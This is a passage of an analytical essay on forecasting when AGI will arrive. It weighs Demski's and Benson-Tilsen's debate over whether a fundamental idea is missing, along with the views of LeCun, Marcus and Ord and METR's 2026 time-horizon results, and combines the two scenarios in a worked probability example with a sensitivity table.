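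A listener at one of their debates compared this to whack-a-mole, because Demski can suggest a fix for each weakness that somebody names but should expect more that nobody has named yet. Demski replied that companies can tolerate failed experiments because they can try again. He also thinks AI doesn't need much originality to speed up AI research. If it does the laborious part, people will have more time to look for new ideas.

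Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would help but doubts that it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. Most researchers never have the kind of idea he means, even with plenty of free time, and he thinks the big companies are mostly working on something else. He puts the chance that their current work leads to AGI by 2030 below 4%.

Their disagreement depends on how large the missing ideas are. The changes of 2022 and 2024 kept the transformer and added new training, so they show that companies can make changes of that size every two years or so. They are much weaker evidence about how long it takes to find an idea as deep as the ones Benson-Tilsen has in mind. But his standard of "truly new" is hard to test. If people stop calling a task creative whenever a model does it, no result could count against him.

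Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus also think AI is missing something major, but they disagree about what it is. LeCun argues that predicting words teaches a model too little about how the physical world behaves, and he wants systems that learn this mainly from video and other sensory data. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Chatbots may already do some of this when they write and run ordinary programs to solve problems, and Marcus counts that in his favour. A forecaster who agrees with him would have to judge how much of this work remains.

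### When a method runs short

A trend can also slow because a method comes to need too much computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses it very inefficiently. A model that learns by imitation can learn from every word it reads, but one trained by reinforcement learning may work on a problem for hours and learn only whether its final answer was right. He expects progress to slow from 2027.

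Early in 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Developers had started with very little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it enormously without using much of their computing budget, but they can't keep increasing it that fast once it takes up a large share of the budget. There was no obvious slowdown by November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

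In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that when an old method stopped turning more computing into better results, new methods allowed scaling to continue. If language models hit a limit, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from where it stopped, at the same rate. On this view, the best forecast extends the trend, whether or not a new method is needed.

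The recent record is even more favourable to the trend than he suggests, since both transformers and reasoning models seem to have made it steeper. But in those cases a good replacement was available at about the right time, and AI has also had long waits. Neural networks lost much of their support around 1970, after Minsky and Papert's proof, and returned to favour only in the 1980s. Allowing a few months for a missing breakthrough seems reasonable if someone has already published the idea, but not if nobody has had it.

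### Original research in 2026

The mathematical results of 2026, such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, weaken the claim that AI can only repeat what people have written. People had posed that problem, though, and could check the answer. Demski's "deductive closure", meaning everything that follows from what people already know, would include many such results but might not include a new way of building minds.

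METR's November tests come closer to measuring the disputed ability. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks need judgment, and a computer can't check the answers to either. These results fit Benson-Tilsen's view, but only one organisation's staff assessed the designs, and a weakness in late 2026 need not be permanent. The evidence would be much stronger if models kept failing at such tasks for several years while their time horizons on checkable tasks kept doubling.

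METR's work at Anthropic gives some support to Demski's other argument, that ordinary help is enough to speed up research. Researchers there told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants, and that fully independent contributions still play a smaller part. If AI caused most of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it did so without much independent research. Benson-Tilsen could accept that figure and still deny that anyone is finding the missing ideas faster, because the figure measures progress on checkable tasks.

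### Combining the two forecasts

A forecaster who can't settle this dispute can still put a probability on each side and combine them. The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate of when AGI will come.

In the first case, current methods are enough to reach AGI, with the sort of improvements companies make every year. Suppose the chance of AGI within five years is then 60%.

In the second case, one breakthrough is missing. Suppose researchers make such a breakthrough every eight years on average and need two more years to develop it. AGI then arrives within five years only if somebody makes the breakthrough in the first three, which has a 31% chance of happening.

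If the two cases are equally likely, the combined chance is the average, 46%. Someone who gives the first case only a 20% chance gets 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 31% = 37%, and someone who gives it 80% gets 54%. These two people disagree strongly about whether an idea is missing, but their forecasts differ by only 17 percentage points, less than you might expect from how heated the argument is.

The other inputs matter about as much. Each row of the next table changes one of them and keeps the two cases equally likely.

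| Input | Pessimistic value | Combined chance | Optimistic value | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI if current methods are enough | 40% | 36% | 80% | 56% |
| Average time to find the idea | 16 years | 39% | 4 years | 56% |
| Time to develop it | 4 years | 36% | None | 53% |
| Number of missing ideas | Two | 33% | One | 46% |

The last row has the largest hidden effect. If two ideas are missing and researchers must find them one after the other, the second case gives only a 5.5% chance within five years. The combined chance then rises from 16% to 49% as the weight on the first case rises from 20% to 80%. Whether current methods are enough therefore matters much more to someone who thinks the alternative is several missing ideas than to someone who thinks it is one. A person close to Benson-Tilsen's position, with a 5% weight on the first case and two ideas missing, would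 get 8%.

The 60% needs at least as much scrutiny, because it doesn't come from a trend line. Extending the trend in METR's time horizons can suggest when AI will do month-long programming tasks, but someone still has to judge how far that is from doing nearly all intellectual work. The rate of one idea every eight years is also uncertain, and would be too low if AI makes researchers much better at finding new methods.

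The weights should change as evidence comes in. Under the first case, there is a 40% chance that five years pass without AGI; under the second, with one missing idea, the chance is 69%. If five years do pass without AGI, someone who began with equal weights should lower the first case from 50% to about 37%. Demski would also lower the yearly chance after that, because he thinks companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the present rate much beyond 2030.
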